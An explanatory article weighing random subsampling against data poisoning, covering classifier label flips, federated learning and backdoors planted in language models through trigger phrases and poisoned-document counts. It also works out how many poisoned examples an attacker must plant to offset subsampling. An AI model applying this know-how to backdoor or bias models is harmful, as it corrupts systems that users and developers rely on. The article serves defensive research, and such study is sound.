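# Random subsampling of training data as a defence against data poisoning: benefits and costs

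## Training-set attacks and what random subsampling does

Data poisoning, also known as a training-set attack, means adding, changing or deleting training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them makes the errors an attacker wants. It is a practical worry because the people who train models seldom produce all of their own data. They collect it from websites, users and contractors, in quantities too large for anyone to inspect every item. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that still appeared in its index. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

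Random subsampling is among the simplest defences against poisoning. The defender trains a single model on a random part of the data, or trains many models, each on its own random draw, and combines their predictions by vote. Unlike filtering, in which the defender tries to find and remove the poisoned examples, subsampling does not require judging which examples look suspicious.

### Fitting a classifier

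A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its training set holds n examples, each an input (an image, an email, a loan application) paired with a label that names its class. A computer represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, so each example can be pictured as a labelled point in space. Training searches a family of rules for the one with the smallest total error on these points. Every example contributes to that total, including any that an attacker controls.

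Suppose a classifier must tell stop signs from speed-limit signs using two features of each photograph, the amount of red in it and the roundness of the sign's outline. Plotted on a graph, the stop signs form one cloud of points and the speed-limit signs another. A linear classifier separates them with a straight line. It computes the score w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w gives each feature a weight and b is an offset, and it labels the photograph "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. The line where the score is zero is the decision boundary, and training tilts and shifts it by adjusting w and b. Neural networks can draw curved boundaries, but they also divide the space into regions with one label each. A small movement of the boundary can change the label of a new photograph close to it, but not of one far away.

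### What attackers want

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by whether they aim to cause errors in general, cause an error on a chosen input, or plant a backdoor.

An attacker who wants errors in general is trying to make the model useless. In the road-sign example, the attacker might plant points labelled "speed limit" deep inside the stop-sign cloud. The fitted line rotates to accommodate them and cuts through real stop signs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages then blocked more legitimate mail. Operators can usually notice this kind of attack because accuracy and other standard measures fall.

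Other attackers want to change the model's output for only one input, such as their own loan application, and would prefer to leave everything else as it was. To do so, they have to bend the boundary around a single point. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They took 100 test images of aeroplanes and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. To do this, they made changes too faint for people to see in 1% of the training images and left the labels alone. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the training method. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but results varied widely across the 900 combinations of image and target class: 58.67% succeeded in all eight trials, and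 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. Images whose predicted label kept changing during ordinary training were easier to attack, as one would expect of points near the boundary.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. For example, an attacker might put a yellow sticker on some of the stop signs in the training photographs and label them "speed limit". The trained model then reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads stop signs that carry the sticker. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the fraction of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. Researchers report it together with the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. If the backdoor is well hidden, this accuracy stays close to the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy of a model trained on unattacked data and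 tested on the same inputs.

In tests presented in March 2026, Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, set general errors and backdoors side by side. They used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. Two of their classifiers, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), draw straight boundaries. The other was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. For the label-flipping attack they picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. For the backdoor they stamped a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of the same percentage of images and labelled them all as class 0. The results at 20% were:

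| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after label flips | Accuracy on ordinary inputs after backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
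| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

The backdoor succeeded at least 96.67% of the time, even at 5%. Small differences in accuracy mean little because the experiment used only one random seed. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the linear SVM lost slightly more accuracy with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%. The labels were also flipped at random, and Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do considerably more damage. The difference between the two attacks is far too large for either caveat to explain.

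Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, explain mathematically why a backdoor reduces accuracy so little. Their model has two clouds of clean points, one per class, and a small third cloud that the attacker makes by taking points from one class, shifting them all in the trigger's direction and giving them the other class's label. Fitting the third cloud moves the boundary slightly, but this lowers accuracy on one clean class about as much as it raises accuracy on the other. The remaining accuracy loss scales with the square of the poisoned fraction, so poisoning a tenth as much of the data causes roughly a hundredth of the loss. The result is exact for a very simple network on bell-shaped clouds. It fits the table's pattern, though at 20% the fraction is no longer small.

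Targeted label flipping can be just as hard to notice. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) studied classifiers that recognise vehicles by sound. Flipping 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify trucks as cars 95.7% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points. At that share, the 48 relabelled trucks would be about a sixth of all the trucks in the training set.

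### What attackers can change

What an attacker can do depends on where the data comes from. Anyone who can send mail to a spam filter or post on a public site can insert examples. Someone with access to the stored data can change or delete them. A dishonest annotator can flip labels without touching the inputs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the inputs but someone else assigns the labels. NIST's example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat database but antivirus products decide how to label them. The attack that Xu and colleagues tested was also clean-label, and a person checking its labels would have found nothing wrong.

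The number of changes an attack needs varies enormously. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label flips that would let some linear classifier fit the altered data and still misread a given test image. With a training set of 1,404 digits, two flips were enough for such a classifier to exist that read one handwritten 0 as a 4. Training won't necessarily find that classifier, though. When they flipped the labels their method had picked and retrained, the digit classifiers gave the intended wrong answer only 17% of the time on average.

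Deleting training data can matter as much as inserting it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers, using a statistical model closely related to logistic regression. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. The researchers, rather than an attacker, searched for the most damaging votes to remove, then refitted the ranking without them to confirm the change. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have made no difference, and such a small removal can matter only when the leading models' scores are close.

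Any proof about a defence has to assume limits on what the attacker can do. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) limits the total number of examples the attacker can modify, delete or insert, but not their content. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) rules out insertion and deletion, and limits how many examples the attacker can alter, how far each one's features and label can move, and how much the attacker can disturb the test input. An attacker who sees the drawn data before corrupting it is also more dangerous than one who has to choose the changes before the draw.

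### One subsample or many

The poison count r is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is r/n, that number divided by the size of the training set. In Khan and Abusaqer's mildest condition n was 8,000 and r was 400, a share of 5%. (A deleted example leaves nothing behind to count, so for deletions r is the number of examples removed.)

A subsample is a random subset of m of the n training examples, and q = m/n is the keep rate. Drawing without replacement gives m different examples, and each training example is included with probability q. Drawing with replacement means putting each example back before the next draw, so the same example can appear several times and the subsample can contain fewer than m different examples. With m = n, only about 63% of the training examples appear. Training many models on random subsamples and combining them is normally called bagging if the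 draws are with replacement and subbagging if they are without, although some authors, including Rose and Oprea, use "bagging" for both.

With a keep rate of 0.1, a subsample of the 8,000 images has 800, of which about 40 are poisoned. That is a tenth as many poisoned images as in the full set, but their share is still about 5%. Whether a single subsample gives any protection therefore depends on whether the attack needs a certain number or a certain proportion of poisoned examples.

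People who train one model on one subsample usually do it to save computation, and any protection against poisoning is a by-product. The work in each pass over the data grows with the number of examples, so training on a tenth of the data for the same number of passes takes about a tenth of the computation. If the subsample includes harmful examples, the model learns from them and nothing corrects it.

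Training a thousand models at a keep rate of 0.1 means processing a hundred times as many examples per pass as training one model on the full set. In return, the defender may be able to prove that an attack fails. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and the paper by Jia and colleagues both train N base models, each on its own random subsample, and take a majority vote. If a base model's subsample contains no poisoned example, the model is the same as it would have been without the attack, provided any randomness in training is the same, and so it casts the same vote. Suppose that without an attack 700 of 1,000 base models would answer "stop" and 300 "speed limit". Each vote that changes sides narrows the gap by two, so the attacker must change 200 votes even to reach a tie. An attack that reaches fewer than 200 of the subsamples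 must therefore fail, regardless of how the poisoned examples are designed or which learning method the defender uses. The defender does not know which subsamples contain poison, but they are drawn without regard to the content of the examples, so the number that r poisoned examples are likely to reach depends only on chance.

A proof of this kind, called a certificate, establishes that a given prediction cannot change while the attack stays within a stated budget. In the notation of Rose and Oprea, w is the training set together with the test input, g(w) is the resulting prediction, and the certificate establishes that g(w′) = g(w) for every altered version w′ that the budget allows. A certificate is of little use if the original prediction was wrong, because it guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

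Voting alone gives no such assurance, as the random forests in the March 2026 tests illustrate. In scikit-learn, the library Khan and Abusaqer used, a random forest by default grows each tree on n draws with replacement, which is a form of bagging. Random label flips hardly harmed the forest, probably because the wrong labels were scattered over nine classes, so the trees made different errors that largely cancelled out in the vote. The backdoor attack gave all its poisoned images the same label. At a poison share of 5%, each of the hundred trees would have had about 250 different triggered images to learn from, and on MNIST the forest assigned triggered images to the attacker's chosen class every time. Voting offers provable protection only if the subsamples are small enough that many of them contain no poisoned examples.

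## How many poisoned examples survive a random draw

How small a subsample must be to have a good chance of containing no poison is a counting problem. When the defender draws m of the n training examples without replacement, every set of m is equally likely. The chance that exactly k of the r poisoned examples end up in the subsample is

P(K = k) = C(r, k) · C(n − r, m − k) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the ways to pick k of the poisoned examples and fill the other m − k places with clean ones, and the denominator counts all possible subsamples. This is the hypergeometric distribution. Its mean is qr, so the expected poison share stays at r/n.

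Each poisoned example contributes q(1 − q) to the variance of K, so if the r examples were drawn independently, the variance would be rq(1 − q). They are not quite independent, because each one drawn leaves one fewer place for the others. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) gives the covariance between any two, which in the present notation is −q(1 − q)/(n − 1). Including this covariance for every pair gives a variance of rq(1 − q) · (n − r)/(n − 1). When poison is a small part of the data, the last factor is nearly 1 and K is approximately binomial, like the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If the defender tosses such a coin for every example instead of fixing m in advance, the covariance is zero and K is exactly binomial.

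### The chance of a clean draw

Suppose 20 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the defender keeps 1,000, a keep rate of 0.1. Two poisoned examples survive on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3:

| Poisoned examples in the subsample | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 or more | 13% |

The first row is approximately (1 − q)^r, the chance that none of the r poisoned examples is drawn if each is drawn independently with probability q. Drawing with replacement makes this chance slightly larger, (1 − r/n)^m or 13.5%, because repeated picks leave fewer distinct examples in the sample.

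At q = 0.5, a single poisoned example survives half of all draws, and the chance of a clean draw, one with no poisoned examples, falls quickly as r grows. For half of all draws to be clean, q can be no more than about 0.69/r. With 20 poisoned examples in 10,000, that means a subsample of about 340, or about 53 if nine draws in ten are to be clean. Jia and colleagues explain bagging's robustness by noting that when poisoned examples are a minority, most subsamples contain none of them. That is true only when the subsamples are small enough. Twenty in 10,000 is a tiny minority, yet 88% of the draws in the table contain at least one. In one of their MNIST experiments, each subsample had only 100 of the 60,000 training images, and with 100 poisoned images about 85% of such draws would be clean.

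Chance has little effect on the proportion of poisoned examples that survive when the attack is large. An attacker who controlled 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M would have about 4,000 left after a draw at q = 0.1. The standard deviation is 60, so the count would almost always fall between 3,800 and 4,200.

### The price to the attacker

If subsampling keeps a fraction q of the data, an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned examples in the training subset must plant 1/q times as many for that number to survive on average. If the attacker needs 20 to survive at q = 0.1, planting 200 succeeds in about 53% of draws, and planting about 280 succeeds in 95%.

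How much subsampling hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to plant each poisoned example. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in language-model agents, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. At a keep rate of 0.1, an attacker would have to plant around 10,000 for about 1,000 to survive. An attacker who needs only one example to survive has a much easier task. At a keep rate of 0.5, planting five equally good versions gives a 97% chance that at least one survives.

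An attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the training data needs no extra examples when the defender subsamples. If the attack works at 2% poison, 200 examples in 10,000 are enough whether the defender trains on the full dataset or a tenth of it, apart from random variation in the sample. Both fixed-share and fixed-count attacks exist. The 1/q factor also applies to rare honest examples, because subsampling removes them at the same rate as the poison.

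### Unlucky draws

In the table above, 32% of draws contain three or more poisoned examples, which gives those draws a higher poisoned share than the full set. A draw with at least twice the full set's share is about as likely as one with no poisoned examples. The standard deviation of the poisoned share, relative to its mean, is about √((1 − q)/(qr)), which depends mainly on the expected number of survivors, qr. It is 67% with 2 expected survivors, 21% with 20, and 1.5% with 4,000.

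Tail bounds guarantee a limit on the chance that a subsample contains far more poison than expected, though the best-known ones are loose when the poisoned share is small. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) collects them in a single notation. The simplest states that the subsample's poisoned share exceeds r/n by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²m). With r = 200 poisoned examples among n = 10,000 and a subsample of m = 1,000, an average of 20 survive, an expected share of 2%. The bound on the chance of a share of 4% or more is 45%. Serfling's refinement, which multiplies the exponent by n/(n − m + 1) to account for the finite training set, lowers this only to 41%. Both formulas ignore how small r/n is, so they must also hold for shares near one half, which fluctuate much more.

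The tighter version is exp(−m · D(r/n + t, r/n)), where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two proportions are. This bound gives 0.036%, or about one draw in 2,800. *Identifying Outliers in Large Matrices via Randomized Adaptive Compressive Sampling* (2014) gives a formula that is easier to use at small shares. The count reaches (1 + ε) times its mean with probability at most exp(−ε²qr/(2(1 + ε/3))). For a doubling, this is exp(−3qr/8), which is 0.055% with 20 expected survivors and 47% with 2. The true probability with 2 is 13%, so for counts that small it is better to add up the exact probabilities.

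When only a few poisoned examples are expected to survive the draw, a single model's subsample may contain none or several times the average concentration, and the defender can't tell which. When hundreds are expected to survive, the poisoned share of the subsample is nearly the same as that of the full set.

### When attackers get a majority: federated learning

Researchers have studied unlucky draws most closely in federated learning, where many clients (such as phones or hospitals) train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. Querying every client in every round uses a lot of resources, so the server usually samples a few at random. To limit the influence of malicious clients, the server can replace the average of the updates with a robust rule such as the median, but this works only if attackers are a minority of the clients sampled in that round. The same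 arithmetic applies, with n clients, r of them attackers, and m sampled per round.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, begin with the extreme case of one client per round. Any attacker drawn then controls the update, and the chance of avoiding all of them for T rounds is (1 − r/n)^T. If a fifth of the clients are attackers, this is about 11% after ten rounds. Larger samples help a great deal. For 150 clients including 30 attackers, the hypergeometric formula gives:

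| Clients sampled per round | Chance of an attacker majority in one round | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.018% | 9% |
| 30 | 0.0003% | 0.2% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − P)^500, where P is the chance in one round. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten characters for 500 rounds in this setting, and training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Attacker majorities are uncommon even with 20 clients, so large minorities of attackers probably did some of the damage. They prove that ln(4T/(1 − p))/D(1/2, r/n) + 2 clients, with the fraction rounded up, are enough to keep attackers below half in every round with probability p. For p = 0.99 that is 57 clients here, nearly twice the 30 at which training worked in the experiment.

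A larger sample is not always safer. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, simulated 200 clients, 15% of them attackers, with a robust rule that tolerates any share of attackers under 33%. When each client joined a round with probability 2%, so that about four took part, attackers reached that limit in over 21% of rounds. One attacker is enough to reach it in a round of three clients, which happens in 39% of such rounds. A round of four needs two attackers, which happens in 11%. The paper proposes holding updates back until at least eight have arrived. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, instead have the server reuse the latest update from every client it did not sample, so that the robust rule always works on the whole population. With 20% attackers and 10% of clients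 sampled, their method was the most accurate of those they compared.

These results apply only partly to subsamples of training data. A data subsample usually holds hundreds or thousands of examples, so poison that makes up a few per cent of the data will never become a majority of the subsample. Federated servers also draw a new sample every round, so a bad draw has hundreds of chances to occur, while a defender who trains one model on one subsample draws only once.

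That advantage disappears if the defender picks a new subset for every epoch (one pass over the training data). At q = 0.1, a given poisoned example has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of 20 such subsets. The model would then train on 17 or 18 of the 20 poisoned examples at least once, compared with about two if it used a single fixed subset.

### Training longer on the smaller set

Training on a tenth of the data saves computing time, which a defender may use to run more epochs. If the number of epochs stays the same, the model sees each surviving poisoned example as often as before, and the total number of exposures to poison falls to a fraction q of its original level. Running 1/q times as many epochs brings the total back to that level. For example, 20 poisoned examples seen ten times each make 200 exposures, and so do two seen a hundred times each. The attack may still be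 weaker after subsampling, because a model may learn more from 20 different examples than from two repeated ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on lists of numbers. The poisoned lists came from a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German, and their prompts contained the name Michael. After one pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 84.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. After ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, with almost exactly the same number of training steps, it did so 72.0% of the time in one set of three runs and 76.7% in another. Cutting the data to a tenth and repeating it ten times preserved most of the effect.

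Repetition did not make up for having very few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists and ten passes through the data, 500 poisoned lists produced German answers 18% of the time, and 400 produced none. The threshold also depended on how many examples the model processed per training step. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 64 or fewer never produced German answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tracked a backdoor across training epochs, using 5 poisoned examples among 10,000. The models wrote short descriptions of computer code, and the trigger was a line inserted into that code. In two of the three models, the attack success rate averaged under 0.01% for the first three epochs and then rose considerably, so repeated exposure strengthened the attack. In the third model, with one type of trigger, further repetition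 weakened the attack, and the success rate fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. Wang and colleagues think the model had by then memorised the five poisoned examples whole and no longer responded to the trigger in unfamiliar code.

Neither experiment drew a random subset from a poisoned collection, so applying their results to subsampling is an inference. The results suggest that reducing the number of poisoned examples gives little protection if the defender trains correspondingly longer on the subsample, unless too few distinct poisoned examples remain for the model to learn the general pattern.

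## Whether attacks depend on the number of poisoned examples or their share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks need a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data. The value of a single subsample depends on the answer. Their experiments were the largest at the time on poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge general collection, much of it taken from the public web.

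### 250 documents at every model size

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models are normally trained on more data, and here each got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

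The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tested it by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase above 200. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded.

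The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share fell to less than a twentieth while the attack stayed about as strong. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could make up for the smaller share, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the number or the share matters. In the runs with half and double the usual data, models of the same size were trained on amounts of clean text that differed by a factor of four, and 250 documents still had a similar effect.

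Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison share between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fed the model batches (the groups of examples processed in one training step) made up entirely of poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining. Four poisoned batches were enough to implant the backdoor each time, even after the longest pretraining, which included about four times as much clean text as the shortest.

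### What a random subset would do to the 250

That study did not test training on a random subset, so any conclusion about subsampling is an inference. Suppose a defender keeps a random 40% of a corpus that contains 250 poisoned documents. About 100 of them would remain, give or take eight, and the attack failed with 100. The defender would also lose 60% of the training data, or 156 billion tokens for the largest model. An attacker who expects this can plant 625 documents instead, which brings the expected number of survivors back to 250. Writing the extra 375 documents is a small burden compared with losing that much data. At the same average length, 625 documents come to about a million tokens, only 0.0004% of the largest training set.

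The effect of milder subsampling is harder to judge, because a keep rate of 0.8 would leave about 200 poisoned documents and the experiments do not show where between 100 and 250 the attack starts to work.

The defender can also lose the benefit by training differently on the smaller set. Extra epochs restore much of the exposure to poison, as explained in the previous section, and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) may also help the attacker. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. However, a backdoor that has to last into a finished product may need more than 250 documents. The pretraining experiments measured success before any safety training, and a simulated version of such training almost removed the German backdoor from Pythia.

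### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the shorter stage after pretraining that adapts a model to a task with a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

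The formula they fitted to these GPT-3.5 results is

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^r),

with n training examples of which r are poisoned. As r grows, 0.9^r shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The size of the dataset has only a weak effect. By this formula, shrinking the training set from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about 6%, whereas a random draw of one tenth removes about 90% of them. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, but the raw results lead to the same conclusion. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random 10,000 contain about nine, far fewer than the 50 to 90 that the attack needed at that size. The attacker would have to plant 500 to 900.

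Two experiments from 2026 also suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Across 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall*, success depended on the number and had no steady relation to the share. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) kept the number of times a model saw poisoned examples near 48,000 while cutting their share from 12.5% to 3.125%. The attack succeeded between 55.5% and 64.5% of the time at every share.

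The number of poisoned examples needed differs greatly from one attack to another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a small fine-tuning backdoor became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with the amount of clean data in a given set-up. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't work out which keep rate would leave too few poisoned examples for the attack to succeed.

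### Whether the survivors still work

These calculations all assume that poisoned examples are interchangeable. If an attacker designed them to work only as a complete set, random deletion would weaken the attack more than one would expect from the number that remain.

In *MetaPoison*, an early study of attacks on image classifiers, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested whether poisoned images still work when most of the images prepared with them are missing. They altered photographs of dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set, too faintly for people to notice, so that a model trained on them would label one particular photograph of a bird "dog". In one version they prepared 500 poisoned photographs together. In the other they prepared 5,000 together but used only the 500 made from the same originals as in the first version. They made six sets of each kind and trained 300 models on each set.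 The sets prepared as 500 fooled about half of the models, and the 500 taken from the larger sets did slightly better.

The researchers had not expected this advantage. They suggest that a larger collection gives the attacker's optimisation more pixels to adjust, which makes good solutions easier to find. The result means that breaking up a set of poisoned images does not make the remaining ones harmless.

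This test left out only poisoned images, though. The training set still held 50,000 images, and 1% of them were poisoned in both versions, so the test doesn't show what happens when clean images are left out at the same rate. Other runs in the same study reduced the amount of poison. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and classes. The success rate fell most between 1% and 0.1%, but attacks could still succeed at 0.01%, which is five images. Because the training set stayed the same size, the number and share of poisoned images fell together, so these runs cannot show which mattered.

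### An attack that follows the share

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Its attack uses fine-tuning data to give a language model a hidden bias in favour of a chosen person, country or religion. The basic version has no trigger. The success rate is how often the model names the attacker's choice when asked for its favourite in 50 different wordings.

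To find out what the attack depends on, the researchers fine-tuned the open model Gemma-3 on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples with varying amounts of poison. The attack worked equally well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 and with 4,000 out of 10,000, which are both 40%. If the number of poisoned examples had been decisive, it should have worked better on the larger set. The researchers note the contrast with the pretraining results.

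A random half of the larger set would contain about 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, which is the smaller set. The comparison is therefore close to a direct test of subsampling, and it suggests that throwing away half the data would have achieved nothing. Similar pairs exist among the 72 pretrained models:

| Attack | Larger training set | Smaller training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
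| Gibberish backdoor, 600M and 2B models | 500 poisoned documents, double the usual data | 250 poisoned documents, usual data | Succeeded on both |
| Gibberish backdoor, 600M and 2B models | 250 poisoned documents, usual data | 100 poisoned documents, half the usual data | Succeeded on the larger only |
| Hidden preference, Gemma-3 | 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples | 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples | Succeeded about equally on both |

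The match in the second row is approximate, because an exact half would have contained 125 poisoned documents. The first two rows show that even when an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, halving the data helps only if the attacker started with less than twice the number needed.

The Gemma-3 comparison covers only one model and one target (Catholicism). With 50 questions per model, a difference of ten percentage points between two models could easily be chance. The comparison could have missed a moderate effect of the number of poisoned examples, but its result is hard to reconcile with a threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents.

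Draganov and colleagues also removed 10% of the training examples at random, as a baseline for judging filters that look for poison. Across four models and four targets, the attack succeeded 55.7% of the time on average after this removal, compared with 51% when nothing was removed. Models trained on clean data named the target less than 1% of the time. The test provides little evidence about subsampling as a defence, because every training example was poisoned. Random deletion left the poisoned share at 100% and cut the number of poisoned examples by only a tenth, so there was no reason to expect the attack to fail, whether it depends on the number or the share.

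To lower the poisoned share, the defender would have to add clean examples from elsewhere. Draganov and colleagues found that this can weaken the attack if the defender has enough trustworthy data. An attacker who can poison 40% of a training set is probably someone who supplied much of it, such as the publisher of a ready-made fine-tuning dataset, rather than someone who slipped a few hundred pages into a web crawl.

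### Damage to overall quality

Attacks that try to make a model worse in general also seem to depend on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on text with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same design, trained for the same time. The percentage by which poisoning raised perplexity on clean text grew approximately as C(r/n)^a, where r/n is the poison share and C and a are constants fitted to the runs.

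The experiment does not separate number from share, because at a fixed training length they rise together. The reason to think that the share matters is theoretical. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data tries to minimise

L(θ) = (1 − r/n) · L_clean(θ) + (r/n) · L_poison(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the two terms on the right are its average errors on clean and on poisoned data. Only the ratio r/n appears. A random tenth of the data has nearly the same ratio and therefore nearly the same minimum, apart from sampling noise.

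Halder and colleagues calculate how far poisoning moves the minimum of the training error. The clean error is roughly a smooth bowl, with its lowest point at the parameters that clean training would find. A small poison share r/n moves the minimum by about −(r/n) · H⁻¹g, where g is the slope of the poisoned error at the original minimum and H describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Because the bowl is flat at the bottom, this shift raises the error on clean data only in proportion to (r/n)². In Seddik and Seddik's simpler model of backdoors, described earlier, the loss of ordinary accuracy is also proportional to the square of the poison share.

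The square relationship did not hold for the language models. Their exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues hypothesise that stopping before the minimum, as pretraining normally does, could produce such exponents. A model trained on a subsample for fewer steps might therefore suffer somewhat more or less damage than the share alone predicts, but there is no reason to expect that keeping a tenth of the data would cut the damage to a tenth.

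### Why a trigger might make the difference

The bowl argument assumes that clean data resists movement in every direction, which is false if the trigger never occurs in clean data. For example, the road-sign classifier from the first section could have a third feature, equal to 1 if the photograph shows a yellow sticker and 0 if it doesn't. In each training step, an example changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, so clean photographs, which have a value of 0, don't change the sticker's weight. Each poisoned photograph moves that weight in the attacker's direction, by less as the model learns the backdoor. If the batch size and learning rate are fixed, the total movement after one pass through the data depends on the number of poisoned photographs, whether there are a thousand clean ones or a million.

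The weight on redness behaves differently, because clean photographs have red in them too. If poison moves this weight away from its best value for clean signs, the model starts to make errors on the clean photographs, and training on those errors moves the weight back. It settles where the two effects balance, which depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

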